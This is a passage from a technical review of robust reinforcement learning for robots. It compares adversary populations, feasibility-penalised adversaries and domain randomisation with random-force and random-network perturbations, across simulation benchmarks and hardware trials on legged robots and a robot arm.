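They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to $\beta$, and choose 0.5. But according to their formulas, when $\beta = 1$ the moving average stays at its starting value of zero, so every real distance counts as larger than usual. The rule therefore lowers α at each update until it reaches zero, and from then on the agent trains with ordinary SAC. If the code follows the formulas, a method that switches its adversary off did almost as well as the best version, with and without the attack. These figures are therefore no evidence that training against action perturbations protected the agent from false observations.

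The tests of changed physics are narrower than the word "real" in some of these papers suggests. Viano and colleagues deploy their policies in the same MuJoCo simulator with a different mass or friction coefficient, leaving the motor response and contact model unchanged. A physical robot can differ from the simulator in all of these at once, and an α that worked on Hopper may suit it as poorly as it suited InvertedPendulum.

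## Simulation experiments that compare adversaries with domain randomisation

Most experiments with a single adversary compared it with ordinary training, so they did not show whether domain randomisation would have done as well on the same tests. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues tested adversarial training and domain randomisation on the same simulated robots. They also argued that one adversary is not enough and trained agents against several.

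### Several adversaries instead of one

Their argument starts from the robot that walks east in a north or south wind. In an example with invented numbers, leaning north earns a reward of 10 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind, leaning south earns the reverse, and careful walking earns 7 in both. If a single adversary always sends a north wind, the agent learns to lean north. If the adversary then switches to a south wind, the agent learns to lean south, and it never learns to walk carefully. With two adversaries, one for each wind, leaning either way averages 5, so careful walking is best.

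Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), the algorithm that Vinitsky and colleagues propose, starts with $n$ adversary networks and repeats three steps.

1. At the start of each run, draw one adversary, with equal probability for each.
2. Let the agent and that adversary act together until the run ends. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.
3. After a batch of runs, update the agent with the data from all of them, and update each adversary with the data from its own runs.

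The adversaries start from different random parameters, but nothing in the algorithm forces them to differ. The hope is that when the agent learns to cancel one adversary, it becomes vulnerable to another.

If the adversaries stopped learning, RAP would be domain randomisation over $n$ environments, one for each adversary. But they keep learning to exploit the agent's current weaknesses, so the environments change.

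With $\theta$ for the agent's parameters and $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\phi_i).$$

Taken literally, this formula makes the extra adversaries redundant, because each $\phi_i$ appears in only one term. Every adversary would pick a worst response to the same $\theta$, so the problem reduces to the one with a single adversary. Any benefit must come from the training process, in which the adversaries respond slowly and the agent has to cope with all of them at once. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge having no compelling theory of why more adversaries help. The population may approximate an equilibrium in which the adversary randomises over policies, or it may just be more likely to include a strong adversary.

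### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues checked whether training had reached a saddle point by pairing each agent with adversaries from training runs with different random seeds. Agents trained with a single adversary earned high returns against it but did very badly against the adversaries from other runs. Training had therefore not reached a saddle point, and the high return at the end of training was misleading.

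Agents trained with three adversaries did well against the adversaries from every run. This result is harder to interpret because those adversaries may have been weaker. Single-adversary and three-adversary training used the same total amount of data, so each of the three adversaries learned from only about a third of it. A fairer test would have paired the agents from three-adversary training with the adversaries from single-adversary training.

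A swapped adversary has also never trained against the agent it faces, so swapping adversaries is a less demanding test than the one Pinto and colleagues used, in which a new adversary trains against a frozen policy.

### Training ranges and held-out tests

Vinitsky and colleagues used Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot. Their adversaries added a perturbation of at most 0.25 to each of the agent's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. The researchers limited the action and the perturbation separately, because otherwise an agent could block the adversary's influence by always commanding full force.

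Their domain randomisation draws two factors at the start of each run, one that multiplies the torso's mass and one that multiplies every friction coefficient. For Hopper, both factors lie between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the mass factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the friction factor between 0.1 and 0.9.

A high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak, so it is a poor guide for choosing learning rates and other settings. Vinitsky and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best average return on a validation set of masses and frictions from the same ranges. Domain randomisation is a strong baseline here because it trains directly on those ranges. But the settings for the adversarial methods were also chosen using those ranges, so the experiment doesn't show how well training against a population of adversaries would work if the designer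 didn't know which masses and frictions to expect.

With the settings fixed, they trained each method with ten seeds and tested it on eight held-out tasks that change only friction. Some parts of the robot, or the floor, get the highest friction factor from the range and the rest get the lowest. The table shows the average returns.

| Robot | No adversary | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
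|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Both populations beat ordinary training on all three robots. Their advantage over a single adversary was large on Hopper, moderate on HalfCheetah and negligible on Ant, where five adversaries did no better than one. The single adversary almost doubled Hopper's return on the held-out tests but lowered it from 1,182 to 1,094 on the validation set. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the single adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* worked better because its designers had carefully chosen where it pushed.

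They also varied the number of adversaries on Hopper, up to eleven, the most that fitted in their computers' memory. The return on the held-out tests increased with up to three adversaries and then generally declined, possibly because each adversary learns from less data when there are more of them. With 100,000 steps between updates, each adversary gets about 33,000 if there are three and about 9,000 if there are eleven.

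### Similar averages, different failures

On Hopper, three adversaries came within 3% of domain randomisation, but the results for the individual tests, averaged here in two groups, show that the two methods are not interchangeable.

| Hopper tests | No adversary | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, F and G | 420 | 1,608 | 1,166 | 2,192 | 2,148 |
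| C, E and H | 557 | 1,683 | 497 | 603 | 590 |

Domain randomisation did about equally well on all eight tests. The populations did better than domain randomisation on five, but on the other three they were hardly better than ordinary training. They trail domain randomisation by more than 1,000 on those three, where the reported standard deviations are between 120 and 370, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Their lead on the other five is less certain, because their standard deviations there are between 630 and 920.

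The overall averages are close only because five of the eight tests happen to favour the adversary populations. With four tests of each kind, training with three adversaries would have averaged about 1,400 and domain randomisation about 1,650. A robot resembling test C would score 610 with one method and 1,660 with the other.

The similar averages are therefore no evidence that the two methods solve the same problem. The trained policies fail differently, so they are not interchangeable. The exact solutions could still be the same, because neither method is certain to have found its best policy.

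High foot friction may explain all three failures. According to the paper's list of tests, the foot has high friction in C, E and G and low friction in the rest, but the populations failed on C, E and H. However, the results table prints H before G, so someone may have swapped the two labels. If so, the populations failed in exactly the tests with high foot friction. Training with domain randomisation had included high foot friction, whereas an action adversary cannot in general reproduce a change in contact forces.

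Domain randomisation also had the better worst case on Hopper, although it optimises average return. Its lowest return on any test was 1,560, compared with 600 for a policy trained against three adversaries. On Ant it did best on every test. Vinitsky and colleagues think all of these tests probably lie outside what their adversaries can produce. If so, the results don't contradict the theory.

### The friction range on HalfCheetah

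The ranking reversed on HalfCheetah, where domain randomisation did worse than ordinary training on all eight held-out tests. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the domain-randomised policy did much better at low friction than elsewhere. They suggest that maximising average return encourages this, because the agent can give up return at some settings to gain more at others.

That explanation is incomplete. On the validation set, which covers the same range as its training, domain randomisation averaged 3,864, while ordinary training averaged 5,659 and five adversaries averaged 6,323. Even if domain randomisation sacrifices performance in some settings for others, it should still have the highest average over the whole range. Training must therefore have failed to optimise that average well, and Vinitsky and colleagues accept that optimisation difficulties were partly responsible.

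They then changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, and domain randomisation became the most robust method. The new range leaves out the most slippery floors and includes the normal friction factor of 1, which the old range excluded. Either change might have made learning easier.

The authors conclude that domain randomisation needs a carefully chosen range and that populations of adversaries avoid this problem. The experiment supports the first claim well. But a population also has settings to choose, including the number of adversaries and the limit of 0.25. Three robots are too few to show that the same values work in general.

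### The same environments under two objectives

The comparison between RAP and domain randomisation changes two things at once. RAP alters actions and searches for bad cases, while domain randomisation alters masses and frictions and samples them evenly. Mankowitz and colleagues had already isolated the difference between searching and sampling in 2019 by giving both methods the same three environments.

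For domain randomisation, three copies of the agent each act in one of the environments, and the learning update averages their errors. The robust agent instead learns from the worst of the three. It did significantly better on both tasks in the comparison, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum.

The choice of tests may have favoured the worst-case agent. For the pendulum, the training settings were 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the test settings were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. (The paper describes these numbers as arm lengths in one place and ball masses in another.) If a larger value makes the task harder, the worst-case agent concentrates on 1.2, the training setting closest to the tests, while domain randomisation weights all three equally. Tests spread evenly between 1.0 and 1.2 might have given a different result.

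The soft-robust agent, which uses an average instead of the worst case, also clearly beat domain randomisation, so pessimism can't explain the whole difference. Some of it may come from how the agents collect data, since both the robust and the soft-robust agent act only in the nominal environment. Mankowitz and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the robust agent does better because it sees more examples, since tripling an ordinary agent's training episodes did not help it.

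Worst-case training, like domain randomisation, depended on a sensible choice of training range. When Mankowitz and colleagues moved the third training setting for the pendulum closer to the test settings, the robust agent improved. When they lengthened the longest training pole on the cart to 3.5 m, far beyond the test lengths of 2.0 to 2.3 m, the robust agent did worse.

### Randomising the wrong quantities

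Vinitsky and colleagues randomised the same quantities in training that they varied in testing, whereas Lien and colleagues (2023) used different quantities for each. They trained MRPO, an existing domain randomisation method, with mass and friction between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then tested it with the robot's size and the strength of gravity between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal.

Their own method, Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPPO), uses the mixture of nominal and worst-case dynamics from their lemma about domain randomisation. It adjusts the mixture during training and doesn't need a list of physical parameters. RAPPO outperformed MRPO in these tests. This suggests that an adversary is useful when the designer doesn't know what will change, but the tests don't show how well MRPO would have performed if it had randomised size and gravity.

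Lien and colleagues use a mixture because a pure worst case can prevent learning. In a small grid world, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and 10 points if it enters a trap. A state adversary can move the agent to the worst neighbouring cell after every step. The agent then never learns that distant cells can lead to the goal, because each update assumes that the adversary will push it away. After twelve rounds of updates, it heads for the trap. With the mixture, some of the goal's value spreads to other cells and the agent learns the right route.

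Something similar may have happened on HalfCheetah. The table shows returns under state perturbations of 0.015, the same size the two adversarial methods used in training.

| Training | Return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,996 | 1,743 |
| Worst-case state adversary | 1,795 | 1,758 |
| RAPPO | 3,087 | 1,568 |

The worst-case method did no better than ordinary training, even against perturbations of the size it had trained for. Each test attack used the agent's own value estimates to find a bad state, so the three agents did not face the same perturbations.

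### Environments that no policy can solve

In the earlier locked-cabinet example, the adversary made training useless by choosing an impossible task. Small limits on action adversaries, such as 0.25, make this less likely. The problem becomes serious when the adversary controls many simulator features and the designer can't tell which combinations are impossible.

Lanier and colleagues call their penalty method Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR). An environment is feasible if some policy can earn an expected return of at least $\lambda$ in it, and the adversary receives a penalty $C$ for choosing an infeasible one. If $C$ is larger than any return the agent could earn, an infeasible environment is always a worse choice for the adversary than a feasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game restricted to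 feasible environments, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance which environments are feasible.

FARR keeps a growing collection of agent policies and environments. In each round it computes an equilibrium between them, trains a new agent policy against the adversary's equilibrium mixture, and adds some randomly chosen environments. The equilibrium determines how often the agent faces each environment, whereas RAP, which also uses a population, draws every adversary equally often.

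They first tested the method in Lava World, where an agent on a small platform looks for a hidden goal. The agent loses 1 point per step for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the surrounding lava, it loses 15 points and the run ends. The goal may be in the lava, and the agent still loses 15 points if it reaches the goal there. With $\lambda = -10$, those goals are infeasible.

An ordinary worst-case adversary always puts the goal in the lava. The agent learns to jump in at once, because this loses 15 points and waiting out the run loses 20. Domain randomisation produces the same behaviour, because most of the possible goals are in the lava. The two methods can therefore produce the same policy because both give too much weight to impossible tasks. An agent trained with FARR learns to search the platform instead.

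Lava World also shows why a collection of policies can help. When Lanier and colleagues trained one agent and one adversary together with the same penalty, the policies cycled and did not converge. The solution requires the adversary to hide the goal at random, but the policies were nearly deterministic for most of training.

They then tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. At each step, the simulator pushes the robot's torso with a random horizontal force of up to 100 units in either direction. The adversary sets the two parameters of the force's distribution. With values of 10 and 0.01, for example, the robot gets an almost constant push at nearly full strength. Domain randomisation draws the same two parameters uniformly, so this experiment also compares an average case with a worst case over one family of environments.

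The ordinary worst-case adversary consistently chose forces that made the task practically impossible, and agents trained against it failed to learn. FARR had the best worst-case return over feasible environments in most of the nine combinations of robot and $\lambda$. Agents trained with domain randomisation were usually vulnerable to some feasible force distribution, but they did well on Hopper with $\lambda = 600$, the highest threshold for that robot. A higher threshold excludes more of the hardest environments, so uniform sampling may have been adequate for those that remained.

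FARR requires a lot of computation because it trains a separate agent in every new environment to estimate whether that environment is feasible. For the evaluation, Lanier and colleagues also trained seven agents on each of 121 force distributions, or 847 agents per robot, to find out which distributions were feasible.

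## Robot trials with random forces, randomised dynamics and learned attacks

The comparisons so far between adversaries and domain randomisation moved policies from one simulator setting to another. A real robot differs from its simulator in ways nobody has fully listed, so a hardware trial is a better test of whether a training method is useful. Like the simulations, it provides little evidence about whether two objectives are equivalent. Most hardware trials use random perturbations, which train policies for good average performance rather than for the worst case.

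### Random forces on a robot arm

Random force injection keeps the simulator's masses and frictions at their nominal values and adds new random forces, averaging zero, at every time step. In 2020, Valassakis and colleagues compared this method with domain randomisation on three tasks with a seven-joint Sawyer robot arm.

- In reaching, the arm moves its tip to within 1 cm of a point just above a table.
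- In pushing, it pushes a block to within 3 cm of a target.
- In sliding, it tilts a cardboard plate so that a block slides to within 2.3 cm of a target.

They ran each policy seven times per target, with three targets for reaching, three for pushing and one for sliding. All methods together took 469 runs on the real arm. The table shows how often the policies without memory succeeded, with counts calculated from the reported rates.

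| Training | Reaching (of 21) | Pushing (of 21) | Sliding (of 7) | Block fell off the plate (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Domain randomisation | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces and sensor noise | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Random forces had the highest success rate on every task. Valassakis and colleagues claim only that the method did no worse than the others, because it did not always earn the highest return. Their caution is reasonable. The difference between 18 and 13 successes in reaching could easily be due to chance. The difference in pushing is too large for that, but all 21 runs used the same trained policy, so they do not show how much the result would change if training were repeated.

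Much of the difference in pushing was already present in simulation. Under the same randomisation as in training, the policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in only 55% of simulated pushes, while the one trained with random forces always succeeded. In sliding, the policies also behaved differently in ways that the success rates don't show. The policy trained with domain randomisation was cautious and never dropped the block or reached the target, while the one trained with random forces was bolder, sometimes dropping the block and sometimes reaching the target.

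The clearest advantage of random forces was that they took less work to set up. They had 7 to 13 parameters to tune, which took a few hours, whereas domain randomisation had 31 to 67, depending on the task, and took several days. For both methods, the researchers began with a guess, ran a hand-written controller on the real arm, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. They also allowed up to two further adjustments after trying the trained policies, but random forces needed none. The result therefore applies when tuning time is short, and domain randomisation might have caught up with more tuning.

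Policies with memory mostly did worse in these trials than policies without it, although they should be able to infer the arm's properties during a run, as Peng and colleagues' policy was designed to do. The policy with memory trained with random forces reached the target in only 2 of 21 runs, and the one trained with domain randomisation in 3. Two methods that explicitly estimate the dynamics also did badly, and one was too dangerous to test fully on pushing. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that runs of six to eight seconds were too short to learn much about the arm, or that the networks needed more tuning. In either case, the policies in these trials could not reach the solution that the average and worst-case objectives share when a policy can identify its environment.

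It is surprising that noise redrawn throughout a run worked at all, since it largely cancels out, while the effect of a wrong mass does not. It may have worked because the arm is fixed to a table and its policy keeps observing the remaining distance to the target, so it can correct a steady error as it moves. A walking robot may fall before it can correct such an error.

### Holding the offset on four-legged robots

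Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, applied random forces to two four-legged robots, ANYmal C and the smaller Unitree A1. At first they perturbed the simulated ANYmal's body as well as its joints. Body forces above 5 newtons or torques above 3 newton metres made it learn to bounce on all four legs at once, a gait that resisted pushes but wasted energy, so they then perturbed only the joints.

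They also tried a random torque offset for each joint, drawn at the start of a run and held until the end. The policy on these robots outputs target joint angles $q^*$, and a simple controller turns them into torques. With an offset $\tau_o$, the torque at a joint is

$$K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q + \tau_o \;=\; K_p\Big(q^* + \frac{\tau_o}{K_p} - q\Big) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint angle, $\dot q$ is its velocity, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are the controller's gains. The offset therefore has exactly the same effect as adding $\tau_o/K_p$ to the agent's action. On ANYmal, where $K_p = 80$, an offset of 20 newton metres moves the target angle by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. Training with held offsets is thus domain randomisation over a very simple set of action adversaries, each of which always adds the same amount.

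Campanaro and colleagues compared several schemes on simulated stairs. The test simulator was different from the training one and modelled ANYmal's motors more realistically. They tested each setting on 50 random staircases, and the robot had eight seconds to climb 2.5 metres forward. In one test, the mass of the robot's body ranged from 22 to 65 kg, although training with random torques had always used 27 kg.

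Policies trained with fresh noise alone did worst. Under changed mass, policies trained with held offsets had a success rate 53% higher on average than those trained with fresh noise alone. So did policies from a mixed scheme, in which half the simulated robots received fresh noise and half received held offsets. Applying both to every robot raised the success rate by 41%. When the researchers mounted an arm on the robot's back, which no policy had trained with, the advantage of held offsets and of the mixed scheme grew to about 62%.

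Held offsets probably account for most of the gain, since they did as well alone as in the mixture. We would expect this from the earlier comparison of lasting and changing disturbances. But the offsets only partly imitate extra mass, because a load on the robot's back presses on a leg only while its foot is on the ground, while the offset also acts as the leg swings.

The comparison with domain randomisation differed from that on the Sawyer arm. Fresh noise was less robust than a standard method that combines extensive domain randomisation with a learned model of the motors. Held offsets and the mixed scheme were often close to it and sometimes better, and they require setting only one or two ranges.

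All these figures come from simulation. The researchers used the mixed scheme on the real robots. ANYmal walked over rough ground indoors and outdoors and carried an arm that it had not trained with, and the A1 recovered from kicks and from slips on wet ground. These demonstrations show that the policies transfer to hardware. They don't include success rates or a comparison with another method on the same robot, so they cannot show that the held offset was responsible for the robots' success.

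### Random networks instead of random numbers

A held offset is the same in every state, but the force from friction, a spring or a soft floor changes as the robot moves. Cha and colleagues therefore use their randomly weighted networks to compute a torque from the robot's state. This is almost literally domain randomisation over adversary policies.

OpenAI had used a similar idea in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), where networks with random weights perturbed the actions of a robot hand. The paper concedes that a trained adversary is a stronger opponent but argues that random networks provide the most diversity.

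In Cha and colleagues' version, the network has two small hidden layers and can add up to 50 newton metres of torque at a joint. They designed it to output zero when its input is zero, assuming that the simulator is nearly right when the robot is at rest and touching nothing. Half of the simulated robots train without any perturbation. The researchers tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Its motors drive the joints through 100:1 gears, which make the joint torque hard to predict.

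The baselines were domain randomisation and a version of Campanaro and colleagues' method. The table gives the main results, and its last three rows cover three separately trained policies per method.

| Test | Domain randomisation | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: success within the training ranges of domain randomisation | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Simulation: success with wider ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
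| Simulation: average speed with springs at the joints (target 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Simulation: policies still walking after 60 s on soft, rough ground | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Real robot: policies that crossed a gym mat with added weight | 0 of 3 | some | 3 of 3 |

The spring result agrees with the mechanics described earlier, because the network receives the joint angles as inputs. The springs had a stiffness of 250 newton metres per radian, so their torque exceeded the network's limit of 50 newton metres once a joint had moved more than 0.2 radians. This may be one reason the robot walked at less than half the target speed even with the best method.

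The first row is harder to explain, because domain randomisation did worse even on the ranges used to train it. The probable reason is that its objective was poorly optimised in training, as on HalfCheetah in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment.

Some features of the comparison favoured the new method. During training, the critic received the exact values of the injected torques and forces, but its listed inputs do not include the randomised masses and frictions. Giving it those values too might have helped domain randomisation. The random-force baseline also replaced the held torque offset, the part that had mattered most on ANYmal, with random variation of up to 20% in each motor's strength. In the spring experiment, domain randomisation averaged only 0.42 m/s before the researchers had added any springs, 0.38 m/s below the target. That is difficult to reconcile with the typical speed error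 of about 0.20 m/s that the paper reports elsewhere for the same method at the same target speed.

On an ordinary laboratory floor, all three methods transferred to the real TOCABI robot and followed speed commands about equally well. Domain randomisation was the most accurate at turning, and random networks were slightly better at walking forwards and sideways. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers fitted different feet that added 3 kg each, mounted extra batteries on the body, and had the robot walk over a 6 cm thick gym mat at 0.4 m/s. In that test, all three policies trained with domain randomisation fell, while all three trained with random networks stayed up.

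This is the best hardware evidence that perturbing forces can prepare a robot for changes that a list of physical parameters leaves out, but it comes from only six policies. If three of them were going to fall regardless of their training, this exact split would occur by chance once in 20 times. The weight and the mat were also tested together, so the trial can't show which of them domain randomisation failed to cover.

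### When randomisation was unnecessary or did not help

A successful transfer does not show that training with perturbations was useful unless training without them would have failed. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, checked this on the Laikago, another four-legged robot. Earlier researchers could not transfer policies directly to the Laikago, even with randomised dynamics, and had to adapt them on the robot.

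Xie and colleagues trained policies to trot and to pace, which means moving both legs on one side together, with no randomisation at all. The policies worked on the real robot straight away. They then made the conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. The trotting robot carried up to 10 kg of bricks, close to the 9 kg it managed in simulation. The pacing robot carried 8 kg, far less than the 20 kg in simulation. Neither could climb a slope steeper than 4 degrees, though simulation had suggested 11 and 13. The simulator was therefore wrong in several respects, but not by enough to prevent ordinary walking. (The hardware figures come from a single policy per gait, because the researchers did not want to damage the robot.)

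To find out why the earlier attempts had failed, they copied two of the earlier design choices: leaving the robot's estimated body velocity out of the policy's inputs, and making the joint controllers about four times as stiff. They trained policies with each change, with and without randomised mass, inertia, controller gain and delay. The table shows the largest disturbance each kind of policy withstood in simulation, averaged over three policies, and whether it worked on the real robot.

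| Policy | Added mass | Delay | Sideways push | Worked on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Yes |
| Pacing, no velocity input | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | No |
| Same, with randomisation | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | No |
| Trotting, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Yes |
| Trotting, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | No |
| Same, with randomisation | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | No |

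Randomisation fixed neither design. It greatly increased the delay the policies could tolerate, but this didn't help because the real delay was under 4 milliseconds. For pacing without velocity, it halved the mass the policies could tolerate, although mass was one of the randomised quantities. The tolerated mass also fell from 18 to 8 kg for the stiff trotting policies, but these varied so much that the drop means little. With the original design, randomisation reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot.

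Random forces did not make up for the missing velocity estimate either. Xie and colleagues trained additional pacing policies with sideways pushes, and these still fell sideways on the real robot. Without the estimate, the policy often could not detect that it was drifting. Widening the family of environments or changing the objective over it does not supply that information.

Randomisation did help when it matched a real difficulty. When Xie and colleagues added delay to the real robot, policies trained without randomisation failed once the delay exceeded about 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay randomised, up to 20 milliseconds, coped with 32 milliseconds. They therefore recommend randomising only the quantities that tests show to matter, though they expect that other robots and faster movements may need more randomisation.

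Their result is consistent with Cha and colleagues', since all of TOCABI's policies also transferred on an ordinary floor. In both studies, the mismatch was too mild to distinguish the training methods, so a trial under normal conditions can make very different objectives look interchangeable.

### A learned attack on a robot trained with random pushes

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* provides the clearest evidence that random and worst-case pushes lead to different policies. The study first tested a simple controller for the ANYmal robot, trained without random pushes and walking on flat ground in simulation. The researchers pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials of four standard tests, which included constant pushes, random pushes and full-strength pushes in random directions. A learned adversary with the same force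 limit made it fall every time.

People also struggled to find the weakness. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to spend five minutes each attacking the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and send it false steering commands. Only three made it fall. The quickest of them needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for an adversary that acted at most five times a second and could not see the joint angles.

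The researchers then trained a similar controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, and trained a new adversary against it with the same force limit. The controller withstood larger forces than one trained without random pushes, but the adversary still made it fall. Both kinds of push had much the same range, so the main difference, as with the edge path, was that the random pushes were sampled while the adversary searched for harmful ones. If the adversary could change its force at every control step, as in the first test, it could also use sequences that the random pushes never contained.

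The controller fine-tuned against the adversary withstood stronger attacks than the other two, especially on uneven ground. But protection against one adversary did not always extend to the next. In another experiment, the initial random pushes came mainly from the front and back, and the first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary made it fall to the right. The robot was protected on both sides only after another round of fine-tuning. Vinitsky and colleagues trained against several adversaries because of this same weakness in training against one.

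The researchers ran these push experiments in simulation because they could not apply such precisely timed forces to a real robot. They attacked the physical ANYmal with false steering commands and errors in its estimate of its own orientation. The controller they targeted was much stronger and had helped its team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. The attack succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, but failed in both when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. The researchers measured natural errors of almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so the attack was plausible, though natural errors do not occur in the most damaging order.

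To repair this controller, they trained a stronger adversary in simulation that could also apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. During fine-tuning, the controller faced this adversary 5% of the time and random perturbations otherwise. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on hardware. The fine-tuned controller also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost it, and it walked over sand and steep paths outdoors. Fine-tuning had little effect on normal use, changing speed errors in simulation by less than 0.01 m/s.

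The fine-tuning that worked here was, in form, domain randomisation with a learned attack added to the distribution, rather than the max-min game of the equivalence theorem. An adversary that received the negative of the agent's reward failed to make the robot fall. It learned instead to make the robot track its speed badly and waste torque, because the agent's reward consists largely of such terms. The successful adversary was penalised for every moment the robot stayed up and earned bonuses for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. The agent maximised its average return over a mixture in which the adversary appeared only occasionally, since frequent attacks can make a policy too conservative.

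### Learned adversaries in robot work since 2025

Newer work applies learned attackers to humanoids. *Keep on Going* trains policies for the 29-joint Unitree G1, including one policy that uses a laser scanner to map the ground ahead. During training, the attacker receives all of the walking policy's observations and simulator data that the robot's sensors cannot provide. Its reward favours attacks when the robot is already in an unsafe state. Like the attacker used against ANYmal, it is therefore selective and does not simply minimise the agent's return.

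*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) adds an adversary to the training of a two-legged robot. Under constant forces on the torso, this raised the average time to fall from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds. The adversary made a larger difference when commands were noisy. At the highest noise level, the policy trained against it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 12% for the policy trained without it. These tests appear to have been simulated, so they are better evidence for the training method than for its value on a physical robot.

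No one appears to have compared, on the same physical robot, a policy trained against a PR-MDP or NR-MDP adversary with one trained with randomised masses and frictions. That experiment would help a designer choose between the two training methods.

Disturbances described as "adversarial" may also be random rather than chosen by searching for a worst case. In *HyperSim* (2026), a humanoid learns to move objects from a deep bin to one of two neighbouring bins. Its "adversarial trajectories" shift the target position by a random distance of 2 to 20 cm along each axis and give it a random orientation. The evaluation on the real robot consisted of 20 trials.

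Robot training now often combines random perturbations with randomised physics. *Ego2Real* (2026), which trains a pair of robot hands, randomises the physical properties of the hands and the object, and draws a command delay and joint offsets for each run. Once the policy is accurate enough, the simulator also jolts both wrists and the object every one to five seconds, with gradually increasing strength. Training then covers both lasting errors and sudden knocks, so the designer does not have to decide whether one can substitute for the other.
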